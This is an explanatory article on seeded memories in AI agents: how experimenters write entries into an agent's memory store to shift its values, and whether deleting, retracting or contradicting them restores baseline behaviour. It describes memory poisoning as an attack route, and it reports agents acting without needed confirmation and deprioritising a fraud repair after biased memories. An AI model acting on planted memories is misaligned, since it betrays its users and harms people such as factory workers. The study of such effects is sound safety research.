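# Whether an AI agent's values return to baseline after seeded memories are removed

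## What seeded memories are and how they can be removed

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network trained to produce text) decides what to do next and ordinary software carries out the decision, for example by sending an email, running code or placing an order. Many agents now also have a memory store, a collection of notes that lasts from one session to the next. Anyone who can write to the store can change how the agent behaves later. A *seeded memory* is an entry that an experimenter writes into the store and that the agent treats as its own past experience or knowledge. The right entry will make an agent start to favour cheaper suppliers, quicker methods or a particular news publisher. Whether removing the entry undoes the change depends on how the memory works.

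### The memory loop

The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change while the agent works. Unless someone retrains the model, anything the agent keeps from one session to the next has to reach the model as text in most designs.

An agent's *working context* consists of its instructions, the current request, the recent turns of the conversation and the results of any tools it has called. This context belongs to one session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session with a fresh context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, two things carry knowledge from one session to the next: instruction files that people write, and notes that Claude writes for itself.

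Notes of this sort sit in an *external store*. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of developer documentation, describes a simple one, a directory of files that the model can view, create, edit, rename or delete by sending requests to the developer's application. The application holds the files, executes each request and sends back the text. An experimenter who runs the application can therefore seed a memory easily by typing a sentence into a file. The model will read that sentence alongside its own notes, with nothing to mark the difference unless the developer adds a mark.

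Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, put the whole cycle into two lines:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(u_t,\; W_t,\; R(M_t, u_t))$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathrm{WRITE}(M_t,\; W_t,\; u_t,\; a_t)$$

In the first line, $u_t$ is the input at turn $t$, such as a user's message, $W_t$ is the working context, and $M_t$ is everything in the store. $R$ is the retrieval step, which selects the entries relevant to the input. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with its frozen weights $\theta$, and $a_t$ is its output, a reply or an action. The second line is the write step, in which the system uses the old store, the context, the input and the output to make the store for the next turn.

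The second line makes removal difficult. Suppose the store holds a seed $s$ and retrieval returns it at turn $t$. The action $a_t$ may then depend on $s$. Because WRITE takes $a_t$ as an input, other entries in the next store may depend on $s$ too. Deleting $s$ at some later turn $T$ leaves $M_T \setminus \{s\}$, which need not equal $M'_T$, the store that the agent would have built if $s$ had never been there. The seed may also affect the store through the outside world, which the formula does not show, because the next input $u_{t+1}$ may be somebody's answer to $a_t$.

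A stored entry has no effect unless the system retrieves it. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) built a test framework that splits the path from store to model into four parts, which a researcher can vary one at a time: the contents of the records, which records are selected for a given turn, how the system words them, and where the text reaches the model (the system prompt, a hidden message, a tool, or a file). Two laboratories can seed the same sentence and get different shifts because they deliver it differently.

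Agents preserve meaning less reliably when they write memories in their own words than when they copy text. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) documents memory stores that turn hedged remarks into firm assertions, which the agent then obeys. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell five Claude models to "prioritize speed here" during a minor coding task. Only 32 of the 575 notes the models wrote afterwards tied the request to that task, and an automated judge classed between 77 and 99% of each model's notes as standing goals. For one of the models, Sonnet 4.6, those notes raised the rate of acting without necessary confirmation from under 1% to more than 50% in new sessions on simulated high-stakes tasks. The agent's own notes had turned a passing instruction into something like a preference for speed over checking.

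Memories also come from other memories. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how a memory layer ordinarily works. It fetches related entries and shows them to the model with the new messages, then has the model write new entries, which it fetches in later rounds. Most of the text in such a store is written by the model. In one of the paper's runs, the model wrote 967 entries from 2,795 turns of conversation.

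### Why researchers seed on purpose

An agent that has worked for months may well have drifted, but nobody can tell which of its thousands of notes changed it or how much each one contributed. Seeding replaces that history with a single entry written by the experimenter, who knows its text, when it was added and how much the agent's behaviour then shifted. The experimenter can compare that behaviour with the agent's *baseline*, which is its behaviour on the same tasks when it has never received the entry.

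Seeding works cleanly only when the experimenter writes the memory directly. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on memory, distinguishes between setting the content that the system commits to memory and supplying fabricated experiences from which the agent forms its own memory. When the experimenter sets the content, they know exactly what the entry contains, and the downstream task stays fixed. When they supply experiences, the agent decides what to conclude. The notes that Liang and colleagues studied came from scripted conversations, so the agent wrote them itself and they are not seeds under the definition used here, although they behave much like seeds once stored.

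In Hagar's own experiment, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in a total of 3,000 trials, with the search results held constant. A memory stating a preference for one publisher raised that publisher's presence among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points.

Testing whether a shift reverses also requires seeded memories strong enough to produce a measurable one, since a return from two points to zero would be lost in the ordinary variation between runs. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found large shifts in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave eight models memories of a user's private habits, such as extreme cost-consciousness or impatience, and then a professional task to which those habits were irrelevant. They measured the share of critical settings in the agent's tool calls that flipped towards a worse value than the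 one it chose with no memory. That share was between 0.38 and 0.83 with the biased memories, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories of the same length and format. In a case built on the interface of a real project tracker, memories of personal frugality led the agent to give the repair of a fraud problem low priority instead of high.

These scenarios are worst cases because a second model rewrote each one over several attempts to make the drift as large as possible. The figures therefore show how far an agent can drift, but little about how often it drifts in ordinary use. This is acceptable, even convenient, for a study of reversal.

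### Seeded facts and seeded values

The memory of an agent that buys goods for a company might contain the entry "this supplier failed an audit" or the entry "I have learned that price matters more than worker safety". Either entry could lead the agent to deny the same supplier the same order, and a researcher who looked only at that decision could not tell which entry had caused it.

The two entries are still different, because the audit entry is a seeded fact and the price entry is a seeded value. The audit entry changes what the agent believes, so the agent will buy differently even if its values stay the same. A *value change* is a shift in what the agent prefers or gives weight to, and it shows in choices across tasks. The audit entry should therefore matter only where that supplier is bidding, while the price entry should tilt decisions between suppliers that the agent has never dealt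 with. The audit entry can also be corrected by looking up the audit, whereas no record exists for checking how much worker safety ought to weigh.

Much of the available work concerns facts rather than values. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026), false information in memory changed 82 of 1,064 answers to multiple-choice questions on technical subjects. The effect varied widely between models. Phi3-14b, a small open model, changed about a third of its cybersecurity answers, whereas GPT-5.4-Mini changed none in two of the three subjects and under 1% in the third. These results are about beliefs and don't show how either model would rank price against safety.

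The experiment by Dabas and colleagues comes closer to testing values, since the same trait shifted choices in seven unrelated professions, but it still doesn't test them directly. Their memories describe the user, so an agent that picks the cheap option may be acting on a mistaken belief about what the user would want, without any change in its own values. A first-person entry like the purchasing one partly rules out that explanation.

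Some evidence suggests that seeded preferences can outlast seeded facts. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) injected false facts and preferences through prompts, tools and response policies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the preferences still showed ten turns later in all ten runs, and the facts in none. But in two other models the facts persisted too, and Wang does not claim a general rule of self-correction. It is safer to check which of the two each experiment measured, and not to treat a result about leaked or corrected facts as a result about values.

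### Three ways to take a memory back

"Remove" can refer to several operations that leave the model with quite different things to read. In the purchasing case, they have the following results.

| Operation | What the experimenter does | What the model can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Takes the entry out of the store, so that retrieval can no longer return it | No entry, and no sign that there was one |
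| Retraction | Tells the agent that the entry was false or invalid | The notice, and often the entry as well |
| Contradiction | Adds "worker safety matters more than price" and leaves the old entry alone | Two conflicting entries, with nothing to settle which one holds |

Retraction is harder when the seeded memory is a value. An experimenter can declare an audit result false, but "Price matters more than worker safety" is not false in the same way. The experimenter can truthfully say only that the agent never had the experience from which it supposedly learned this value, and the agent could accept that and still keep the preference.

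Adding a notice or an opposing entry leaves the seeded memory in the store. If the new text is stored as a separate item, a query about supplier bids may retrieve only the seeded memory, and the model then reads it exactly as it did before the attempted correction.

Deletion looks cleanest, but it also leaves a gap because it changes only the store $M_t$ and not the working context $W_t$. If the agent fetched the entry earlier in the current session, the text may remain in context until the session ends. By then, the agent may already have acted on it. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) includes a version of this within a single task. A memory appears only at the agent's first decision, so the experimenters can see whether a wrong first step persists or the agent recovers.

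Commercial products offer similar choices. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lets users correct a remembered detail, mark it "Don't mention this again", or delete it. The "Don't mention" option reduces later references but leaves the source in place. Deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory that came from it, so a user who wants the information gone has to delete both, then check files, connected apps and the memory summary for it.

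Some data left behind after a memory is deleted poses a privacy risk but has little effect on the agent's behaviour. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory layer, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table, where someone who steals the database can read it. Unless the agent's retrieval step also reads that table, the text never reaches the model and cannot affect its choices. When the concern is the agent's values, a memory counts as deleted if nothing from it can still enter the model's context.

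### A purchasing agent, ten sessions later

In an invented case, a clothing company uses an agent to buy from factories, one session a week. Before the first session, an experimenter adds the entry "I have learned that price matters more than worker safety" to its memory. The agent retrieves this entry whenever it compares bids, and it writes a summary of the week at the end of each session. In the fourth session, it drafts a supplier policy that ranks bids by unit price and treats a factory's safety certificate as optional. In the fifth, seventh and ninth sessions, it places orders with the cheapest factory, which has no certificate. After the tenth session, the experimenter deletes the seeded entry.

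The entry is gone and the weights never changed. What still exists is this:

- ten weekly summaries, several of which record the choice of the lowest bid as normal practice;
- the supplier policy, which the agent will fetch the next time it compares bids;
- three orders, with their contracts and deliveries, and an order history in which the cheap factory now appears as the established supplier;
- the context of the tenth session, seed included, if nobody has closed it.

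None of the first three needs to contain the seed's words, so seeded values can be harder to find than the secrets used in most deletion research. Ameur and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to forget a message containing her door code. The code also survives in a summary, an extracted fact and a profile entry, but a search for its digits will find it. A search of the purchasing agent's store for "worker safety" might return nothing, even though the policy still produces the same orders. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where a single item can leave derivatives: dialogue logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, stores it shares with other agents, and audit records. Recording each item's *lineage*, meaning what was in view when the agent wrote it, would at least narrow the search.

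However, the survival of these objects does not prove that the seed still has any effect. An agent that never held the seed would also have written ten summaries, and it might still have drafted a policy that put price first or picked the cheap factory once or twice. The right comparison is the same agent after the same ten weeks without the seeded sentence, rather than the agent as it was before the first session, because ten weeks of bids and deliveries would have taught it something anyway. Researchers can approximate that agent with a *twin run*, which repeats the inputs and leaves out only the seed. They can express what is left of the shift as a *residual ratio*, where 0 means full return to baseline and 1 means none. Some of the shift may well remain, as it did in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), which restored an agent's original self-description but left its accumulated memories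 in place. Models also vary from run to run, so a match means the same choices at the same rates over many tasks, and a single order is weak evidence of one. The test for the purchasing agent, and for any other, is whether it chooses after removal as it would have chosen had it never held the memory.

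## Measuring whether an agent's values have returned to baseline

A language model with fixed weights works out its output from those weights and its input, and from nothing else. Write $x$ for the whole input and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. Suppose the input after a removal is exactly what the model would have received if the seeded memory had never existed. Then

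$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{base}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{after}}) = p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{base}})$$

and the agent is back at baseline by construction. Two particular outputs may still differ, because most systems draw words at random from these probabilities, but they will differ only as two baseline runs would. The condition is strict. The whole input includes the system prompt, every retrieved entry, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. The provider also has to serve the same model with the same sampling settings.

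Experiments that nearly meet this condition find a return to baseline. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, pressed seven open-weight models towards wrong answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks and then tried several ways of undoing the pressure. Deleting the whole history returned all 14 combinations of model and benchmark to their clean behaviour, as expected, since what remained was almost the clean prompt. The experiment concerned facts, but the same argument applies to values.

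A memory swap supports the same conclusion. In a simulated society of 50 agents, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) gave one agent another's memory store and conversation history but left its persona prompt unchanged. The agent then behaved like the one whose memory it had received. However, the study measured activity (messages sent and partners addressed) rather than values, and one of the two memories came from an agent that had already stopped sending messages, so part of the transferred behavior was inactivity.

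Any residue must therefore come from something that survived the removal. This could be the notes, orders and open session left over in the purchasing case, another agent that picked up the value and repeats it, or the model's weights, if someone has retrained the model on the agent's output. Ameur and colleagues also list index files and backups, but these matter only if retrieval can still reach them.

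### The residual ratio

The natural unit for a residue is the shift that the seed caused in the first place. Suppose an experimenter scores the purchasing agent from 0 to 10 on the weight it gives to worker safety, averaged over many choices between bids. Let $B$ be the baseline score, $S$ the score with the seed in place and $R$ the score after removal. The residual ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{R - B}{S - B}$$

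With a baseline of 7.0, a seeded score of 3.0 and a score of 5.4 after deletion, this gives

$$\rho = \frac{5.4 - 7.0}{3.0 - 7.0} = \frac{-1.6}{-4.0} = 0.40$$

Deletion undid 60% of the shift, and 40% remained. The ratio can also be negative, which means the agent now cares more about safety than it did at baseline, or above 1, which means the shift grew after the seed was removed.

The result depends on what the baseline agent had in its store. Suppose the 7.0 came from an agent with an empty memory. The agent after deletion still holds ten weeks of ordinary notes about invoices and delivery dates, and such notes might move its choices without any help from the seed. To find out, the experimenter runs an agent with harmless memories of the same kind and length. If that agent scores 6.6, then 6.6 is the fairer baseline, and the ratio becomes

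$$\rho = \frac{5.4 - 6.6}{3.0 - 6.6} = \frac{-1.2}{-3.6} \approx 0.33$$

The correction matters most when the agent has recovered. An agent that scored 6.6 after deletion would have returned completely, but its residue would still be 0.10 when measured against the empty-memory baseline.

Harmless memories can change scores of this type. In *Shachi* (2025), agents built on GPT-4o-mini took a test of cognitive biases while still holding memories from unrelated simulations. Memories of a simulated economy made the agents more attached to what they already owned and less sensitive to losses, even though nobody had seeded a preference. The experimenters ran this only three times, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but loss aversion is similar enough to a value that unrelated memories may also distort measurements of values.

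A weak seed causes a different problem, because $S - B$ sits in the denominator. If the three scores have independent standard errors $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_B$, the standard error of the ratio is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\rho) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \rho^2\sigma_S^2 + (1-\rho)^2\sigma_B^2}}{|S - B|}$$

If each score has an error of 0.2, the ratio of 0.40 in the purchasing example, where the seed moved the score by 4 points, has an error of about 0.06. If the seed had moved the score by only 0.4 points, the same ratio would have an error of about 0.62, so it would be compatible with both full return and no return.

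Some seeded memories may never change an agent's values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) assigned value profiles from the World Values Survey to about 1,200 simulated people and had them discuss topics such as unemployment benefits and farmers' water use. More than half of the simulated people failed to express their assigned values from the outset, while only 2 to 7% drifted later. An experimenter who measured values only at the end of those conversations could mistake a value that was never adopted for one that had faded.

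So the experimenter should confirm the shift before removing any memories, using different tasks from those used to calculate the ratio. If the same tasks are used, keeping only the runs with a large shift will favour runs in which $S$ was extreme by chance.

Many deletion studies can't produce a ratio because they lack one of the three scores. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that had seen a secret code, after the record containing it was deleted, with a matched agent that had never seen the code. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a single question recovered the code from the first agent in about two thirds of cases and never from the matched agent. This gives $R - B$. But the benchmark has no agent that saw the code and kept the record, and Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that without one they cannot estimate what fraction survived.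 If the model would have recalled the code only two thirds of the time with its memory intact, deletion had no effect. The benchmark also measures leaked information rather than values.

### Choosing what to compare with

The agent as it was before seeding is a poor baseline because the agent has since learned from its work and the work itself changes. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering January 2000 to August 2001, and counted unsafe replies such as leaks of private information. Violations accumulated both for the agent with memory and for one without it, as the company neared collapse and the messages became more sensitive. Similarly, a purchasing agent might start choosing cheaper factories in week six because the price of cotton had gone up.

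A twin run gives two copies of the agent the same inputs, so anything that happened to both, such as a change in cotton prices, drops out of the comparison. *ConMem* (2026) applies the idea to single responses by having the model answer the same question with and without a memory, under identical settings. It also assesses whether the memory changed the answer separately from which answer is better, because quality varies between generations even when the memory is the same.

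For an agent that acts, "the same inputs" can mean either a fixed recording or a simulation that responds to each copy's actions. With a recording, both copies receive the same supplier emails in week five whatever they ordered in week four. In a responsive simulation, the suppliers react to each copy's orders. The recording blocks any effect the agent's actions would have on its later inputs, so it measures what survives in the memory store. The simulation includes those effects and is closer to what a company would experience. An experimenter who runs both can subtract the recording's result from the simulation's to get a rough estimate of how much the agent's actions contribute.

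The comparison also needs several unseeded twins, because even copies that never held the seed will drift apart. Each samples different words, writes slightly different notes and later reads those notes back. The spread among the twins shows how much drift is ordinary, and any lasting effect of the seed has to stand out from it.

Measuring the agent can change it. If the experimenter asks it every week how it ranks price and safety, it may store its answers and start to follow them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this by testing read-only snapshots of an agent's memory. They built each snapshot from the first $\ell$ interactions and ran a fixed set of requests against it without storing the answers. They also ran every request without memory, and attributed a violation to memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced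 to a retrieved entry. They measured safety violations, but the same procedure would work for choices between bids.

Two recent benchmarks show how to set a baseline for something closer to values. In MEMDRIFT, the benchmark behind the shifts in tool settings described earlier, Dabas and colleagues ran 105 professional scenarios with no memory, with five or six neutral memories and with the same number of biased ones. The neutral memories are mundane episodes from the user's private life. If $r_n$ is the share of critical settings that flips from the no-memory value to a worse one with neutral memories, and $r_b$ the share with biased ones, the effect is

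$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

Across the eight models, the effect ranged from 0.33 to 0.78. The neutral rate includes settings that flip because the agent has any memories at all and settings that flip because the model made a different random choice on that call, both of which belong in a baseline.

Dabas and colleagues also tested whether the drift came from the wording of the memories. They gave each scenario a biased set written for a different scenario, so that the memories and the task no longer shared distinctive words. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 only 41%, so more than half of the effect measured in GPT-5.4 came from matching words. A seed that mentions "price" might likewise nudge an agent towards an option labelled "price-optimised" without changing its values more broadly, so a test of values needs tasks that don't repeat the seed's vocabulary.

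In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons models give for their answers. They chose 422 questions with no correct answer, about topics such as workplace conflicts and career decisions, for which three human annotators agreed that the asker's personal traits should make no difference. A second model labelled each step of the written reasoning with one of 11 value categories, grouped under social, practical, protective and personal concerns. This produced a sequence of values for each question, with the sequence produced without memory serving as the baseline.

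One of their two distance measures lines up the two sequences, allows steps to stretch, and counts the mismatches on the best alignment:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\max(n,m)} \min_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} \mathbf{1}[v_i \neq u_j]$$

Here $v_1,\ldots,v_n$ is the baseline sequence, $u_1,\ldots,u_m$ is the sequence with memory, and $\pi$ is an alignment that keeps both in order. For example, if the baseline sequence is (protective, protective, practical) and the sequence with memory is (protective, personal, practical), the best alignment has one mismatch and the distance is 1/3.

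A model asked the same question twice won't give identical reasoning, so Fang and colleagues measured a noise floor by putting meaningless material, such as filler words, blank space or stray punctuation, before the question. Compared with repeated runs with nothing added, this raised the distance by 11.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.0% on the small model Qwen3-4B. Neither increase was statistically significant. As a positive control, they used major life events, such as bereavement or job loss, which should change how anyone weighs things. These raised the distance by 77.8% on Sonnet and 23.2% on Qwen.

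After fixing both ends of the scale, they tested ten kinds of stored facts about the user, such as age, occupation or disability. Every kind shifted the reasoning of all four models by more than the noise floor. On the second distance measure, which also compares how often each value appears, the shifts were 0.75 to 0.98 standard deviations for Qwen3-4B, 0.77 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and roughly half as large for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1.

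DRIFTLENS measures expressed values more directly than MEMDRIFT does, but it measures only how far an agent is from baseline, not in which direction. An agent that moved from safety towards price could be as far from baseline as one that moved from safety towards loyalty. This is tolerable at the end point of a reversal test, because an agent that has come back must be close to baseline whichever way it went. The distance could mislead when an agent is only partway back. MEMDRIFT counts only flips towards the worse value, so its score has a direction, which makes the residual ratio easier to interpret.

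### Tallam's experiments with a restored self-description

The closest published figure to a residual ratio for an agent's dispositions comes from Tallam. In the first experiment, Tallam gave gpt-4.1-mini a self-description to read before every task. The original described a careful agent that is open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one describing a concise and decisive agent, and put the agent through conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. The agent decided which of these conversations to store in memory. Tallam then restored the careful description and left the memory alone.

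The test had five difficult workplace decisions, such as whether to roll out a security patch when monitoring data is incomplete. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored the responses from 1 to 7 on how strongly they showed the decisive trait. A later pilot used ten similar tasks and two other models, and measured how far each response was from the control response on the same task.

| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Trait score, first experiment | Distance from control, gpt-4o-mini | Distance from control, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
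|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Present | 7.0 | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Reverted | Careful | Present | 5.4 | 0.149 | 0.145 |

In the first experiment, the ratio is $(5.4 - 2.0)/(7.0 - 2.0) = 0.68$, so about two thirds of the shift towards decisiveness remained after the careful description was restored.

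The meaning of the 0.68 is less clear. Users in the training conversations made standing requests, such as asking the agent to remember that for this team "speed and momentum matter more than completeness". An agent that finds such a request in its memory and gives a quick answer may just be doing what its user asked. Tallam did not test a careful agent that stored the same requests but never had the decisive description, so the experiment cannot separate following a request from a lasting change in the agent. The judge model also saw which self-description was active when it scored each response, so the scoring was not blind. The edit alone had already raised the trait score to the top of the scale, so the score could not show any further increase from the memory.

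The pilot removed the judge. Tallam ran gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 through the same four conditions with three random seeds, producing 240 responses. The main measure was embedding distance, which converts each text to a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists. The ratios were 0.784 for gpt-4o-mini (95% confidence interval 0.719 to 0.849) and 0.796 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.744 to 0.854). A second measure, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into the other, gave 0.917 and 0.954. Tallam had decided two days earlier that a lower bound above 0.30 in both models would justify a larger study.

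The identical-input argument shows that these ratios are not strong evidence of residue. The pilot's memory was a fixed set of 50 questions and answers about software, which Tallam prepared in advance and placed in the context. The models wrote none of it, so the reverted agent read exactly what it would have read if nobody had ever edited its description: the careful description, the 50 items and the task. Its output therefore cannot depend on the edit. Tallam leaves two explanations open, a lasting effect of the edit and a general sensitivity to changes in context, but only the second is possible on the design as described. The pilot measured how far 50 irrelevant items move a response, as a share of how far the items and the edit together move it.

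The distances in the table fit that reading. For gpt-4o-mini, the reverted responses were about as far from control as the responses with the edit alone (0.149 against 0.153). For Claude Haiku 4.5, they were further away.

The pilot also had no noise floor. Tallam compared each control response with itself, which gives a distance of zero, and so counted every other difference as drift. If a meaningless change to the context moved gpt-4o-mini's responses by 0.10 (an invented figure), subtracting that from both averages would lower the ratio from 0.76 to 0.51.

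Differences in length also distort the character measure, because turning a short text into a long one takes many insertions regardless of content. Responses from gpt-4o-mini averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition, 508 with the edit alone, 318 with the edit and the memory, and 575 after the revert.

The method of averaging also affects the result. The reported 0.784 is the mean of 30 separate ratios, while dividing the average distances gives 0.760. Tallam had planned to discard any pair whose denominator was practically zero, but none was. With weaker seeds, the two results could differ much more, and dividing the average distances is usually safer.

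Neither experiment both restored the careful description and cleared the memory. Tallam plans to include that condition in a study of 2,700 responses, together with one that fills the context with inert text of the same length. Tallam notes that once the description is back and the memory is empty, the model receives byte for byte the same input as in the control condition, so its drift must be zero apart from sampling noise. The condition therefore checks the apparatus and provides no information about the agent. The paper reports no results from the larger study, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

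The more basic limit is that Tallam removed an instruction and kept the memory, whereas a seeded-memory experiment removes the memory and leaves the agent's instructions unchanged throughout. The ratio of 0.68 is therefore not an estimate for seeded memories. Tallam's experiment does give a reason to examine derived notes closely, since the stored text outweighed a clean self-description.

### A full test with seeded values

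Testing whether an agent's values return to baseline requires agents with three kinds of history. Some receive a memory containing the seeded value, some receive a neutral memory of the same form and length, and some receive no memory. Each agent then works through the same sessions and writes its notes as usual. At fixed points, the experimenter saves the agent's state and makes several copies of it. One copy keeps the memory, and in each of the others the experimenter deletes, retracts or contradicts it.

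The neutral histories need to go through the same removal procedure as the seeded ones, because removal can have effects of its own. A notice that an entry was invalid is new text for the model, and a statement such as "worker safety matters more than price" may push an agent towards safety even if it never held the opposite view. Saleh and colleagues put the agent that never saw the secret through the same deletion procedure as the agent that did. Xie and colleagues also use paired controls in their benchmark of requests to forget.

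Experiments should vary the number of sessions between seeding and removal, for example using zero, one and ten. With zero sessions, deletion restores the original input exactly, so the ratio must be zero within the noise. Any other result means the set-up is faulty, for example because it kept a cached copy of the entry. Ten sessions give the agent time to write summaries and policies. If the ratio rises with the delay, the seeded memory's influence probably persists through the derived notes and the agent's actions.

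The seeded copy that keeps its memory must be tested at the same point as the copy that loses it, because some effects fade on their own. Wang injected personas into Llama-3.1-8B and found them in 90% of runs at the start and in 10% ten turns later, though nothing had been removed. An experimenter who deleted such a persona at turn five and tested at turn ten would see a large recovery, most of which would have happened without the deletion.

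Branching keeps the number of runs manageable. The seeded and neutral histories have four branches each (kept, deleted, retracted, contradicted) and the empty history has one, for a total of nine. With three delays, there are 27 conditions. Twenty runs of each kind of history make 60 ten-session runs, and the frozen copies from those runs provide 20 agents for each condition.

Every agent then faces two kinds of test. One asks about its values directly, for example how much price should count against worker safety in choosing a factory. The other has it choose, many times, between suppliers that it has never dealt with. If supplier A is safer than supplier B by $\Delta s$ and cheaper by $\Delta p$, a standard model of choice is

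$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_s \Delta s + \beta_p \Delta p)}}$$

The experimenter varies the two differences and estimates the weights $\beta_s$ and $\beta_p$ from the agent's choices. This separates seeded facts from seeded values, because a fact about one factory changes $\Delta s$ in that factory's bids, whereas a value changes the weights. The ratio $\beta_s/\beta_p$ is the saving the agent will give up for one more point of safety. The agent has returned to baseline when this ratio has returned to its baseline value.

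The design needs both tests because they may disagree. In Tallam's first experiment, a reviewer who read the restored self-description would have concluded that the agent was careful again, but the judge's score for how well the agent's responses matched that description had fallen from 7.0 to 3.6. Atif and colleagues make a related objection to survey-style tests, that values stated in isolation may not appear in conversation.

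Scoring errors can make a removed value appear to persist, or a persisting value appear to be gone. Wang found that a keyword detector had a false-positive rate of 83% on factual items, because replies that corrected a false claim still contained its keywords. The same detector would flag an agent that writes "I no longer put price above safety." Saleh and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their prompt asked for the answer in one field but the scoring program read another, so it counted some replies that disclosed the secret as failures to recall it. Keeping the raw replies makes both errors easier to catch.

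Researchers also need to decide beforehand when an agent counts as restored. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, since a small or noisy study can easily produce one even if a difference remains. Shnaidman's strict rule has five conditions, all of which must hold after recovery. The probability of the wrong answer that the user had pushed must be within 0.025 of its clean value, accuracy may fall by no more than 0.010, and three other measures of the answer probabilities have their own limits. For values, the corresponding rule would require the whole confidence interval of the residual ratio to fall within a narrow band around zero, such as −0.1 to 0.1. The later discussion of restoring an agent covers a stricter formal criterion, which compares the agent's state with the one it would have had if the memories had never been seeded.

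As of October 2026, no known study seeds values in an agent's memory, removes them and measures how far its choices return to baseline, though one may exist that is hard to find. In its survey of agent memory, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists residual influence as untested for systems whose stored memories can be edited. It also notes that an audit of what remains after deletion did not test whether the information came back over time. Separate studies already contain all the parts of the design. Saleh and colleagues delete memories and use a twin agent that was never exposed to them, but they test secrets rather than values. Dabas, Fang and their colleagues report shifts in agents that still have access to the memory.

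## Deleting a memory after the agent has written notes from it

After a seeded memory is deleted, an agent can still reread any notes it wrote while that memory was in its context. These derived notes are the most direct way for a seeded value to persist, because ordinary retrieval keeps returning them to the agent.

### From the seeded entry to the agent's own policy

In the purchasing agent's first week, retrieval returns the seeded memory, "I have learned that price matters more than worker safety", alongside the week's bids. The agent picks the cheapest bid and ends the session with a summary: "Ordered 4,000 shirts from Factory C, lowest unit price. No current certificate, accepted." In the fourth week, retrieval returns the seeded memory and three weekly summaries, and the agent draws on all of them to draft the supplier policy: "Rank bids by unit price. Certificate optional." From then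 on, the agent sees the policy whenever it compares bids, and each new summary records another order placed under that policy.

After the tenth week, the experimenter deletes the seed. In week eleven, the agent searches its store for anything relevant to a new set of bids and retrieves the policy and some of the summaries. It chooses from almost the same text as before, with one line missing. Nothing connects the policy to the seed unless the developer recorded the connection when the agent wrote the policy. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in user profiles, where a claim may stay active after someone removes the conversation that supported it.

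Deleting the seed early may not help much either. If the experimenter deletes it in week two, the agent can still use the first week's summary to write the policy in week four.

An agent can also add copies of a memory by writing new notes each time it retrieves it. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, gave four memory systems an outdated claim for each of 190 questions and compared three conditions. In the first, the system stored the claim once. In the second, it also retrieved the claim six times without writing anything. In the third, it wrote a reworded version back to the store after every retrieval. Retrieval alone left the claim's share of later search results essentially unchanged, but writing back raised that share sharply in all four systems. The share then stayed nearly flat over 30 further queries during which the systems wrote nothing.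 The claims concerned facts, not values, and the experiment tested correction, not deletion, but the extra copies would also remain if the original claim were deleted.

Their measure of this share, Echo Density, shows why copies matter. For a list of $N$ retrieved entries it is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k\, d_k\, m_k, \qquad g_k = \frac{1/\log_2(k+1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} 1/\log_2(j+1)}$$

where $d_k$ is 1 if the entry in position $k$ is the old claim or one of its descendants and 0 if it is neither, and $m_k$ is how close the entry is in meaning to the claim, from 0 to 1. The weights $g_k$ add up to 1 and are larger near the top of the list. Suppose the purchasing agent retrieves five entries. If the seed is at the top and has no descendants, the density is 0.34, and deletion takes it to 0. If two notes with a similarity of 0.9 sit just below the seed, the density is 0.68. Deleting the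 seed moves both notes up a place and leaves 0.50, so deletion has removed only about a quarter of the exposure.

The measure would understate the problem for values. "Certificate optional" is not very similar in meaning to the seeded sentence, so the measure would give the policy little weight even if it determined how the agent handled every order.

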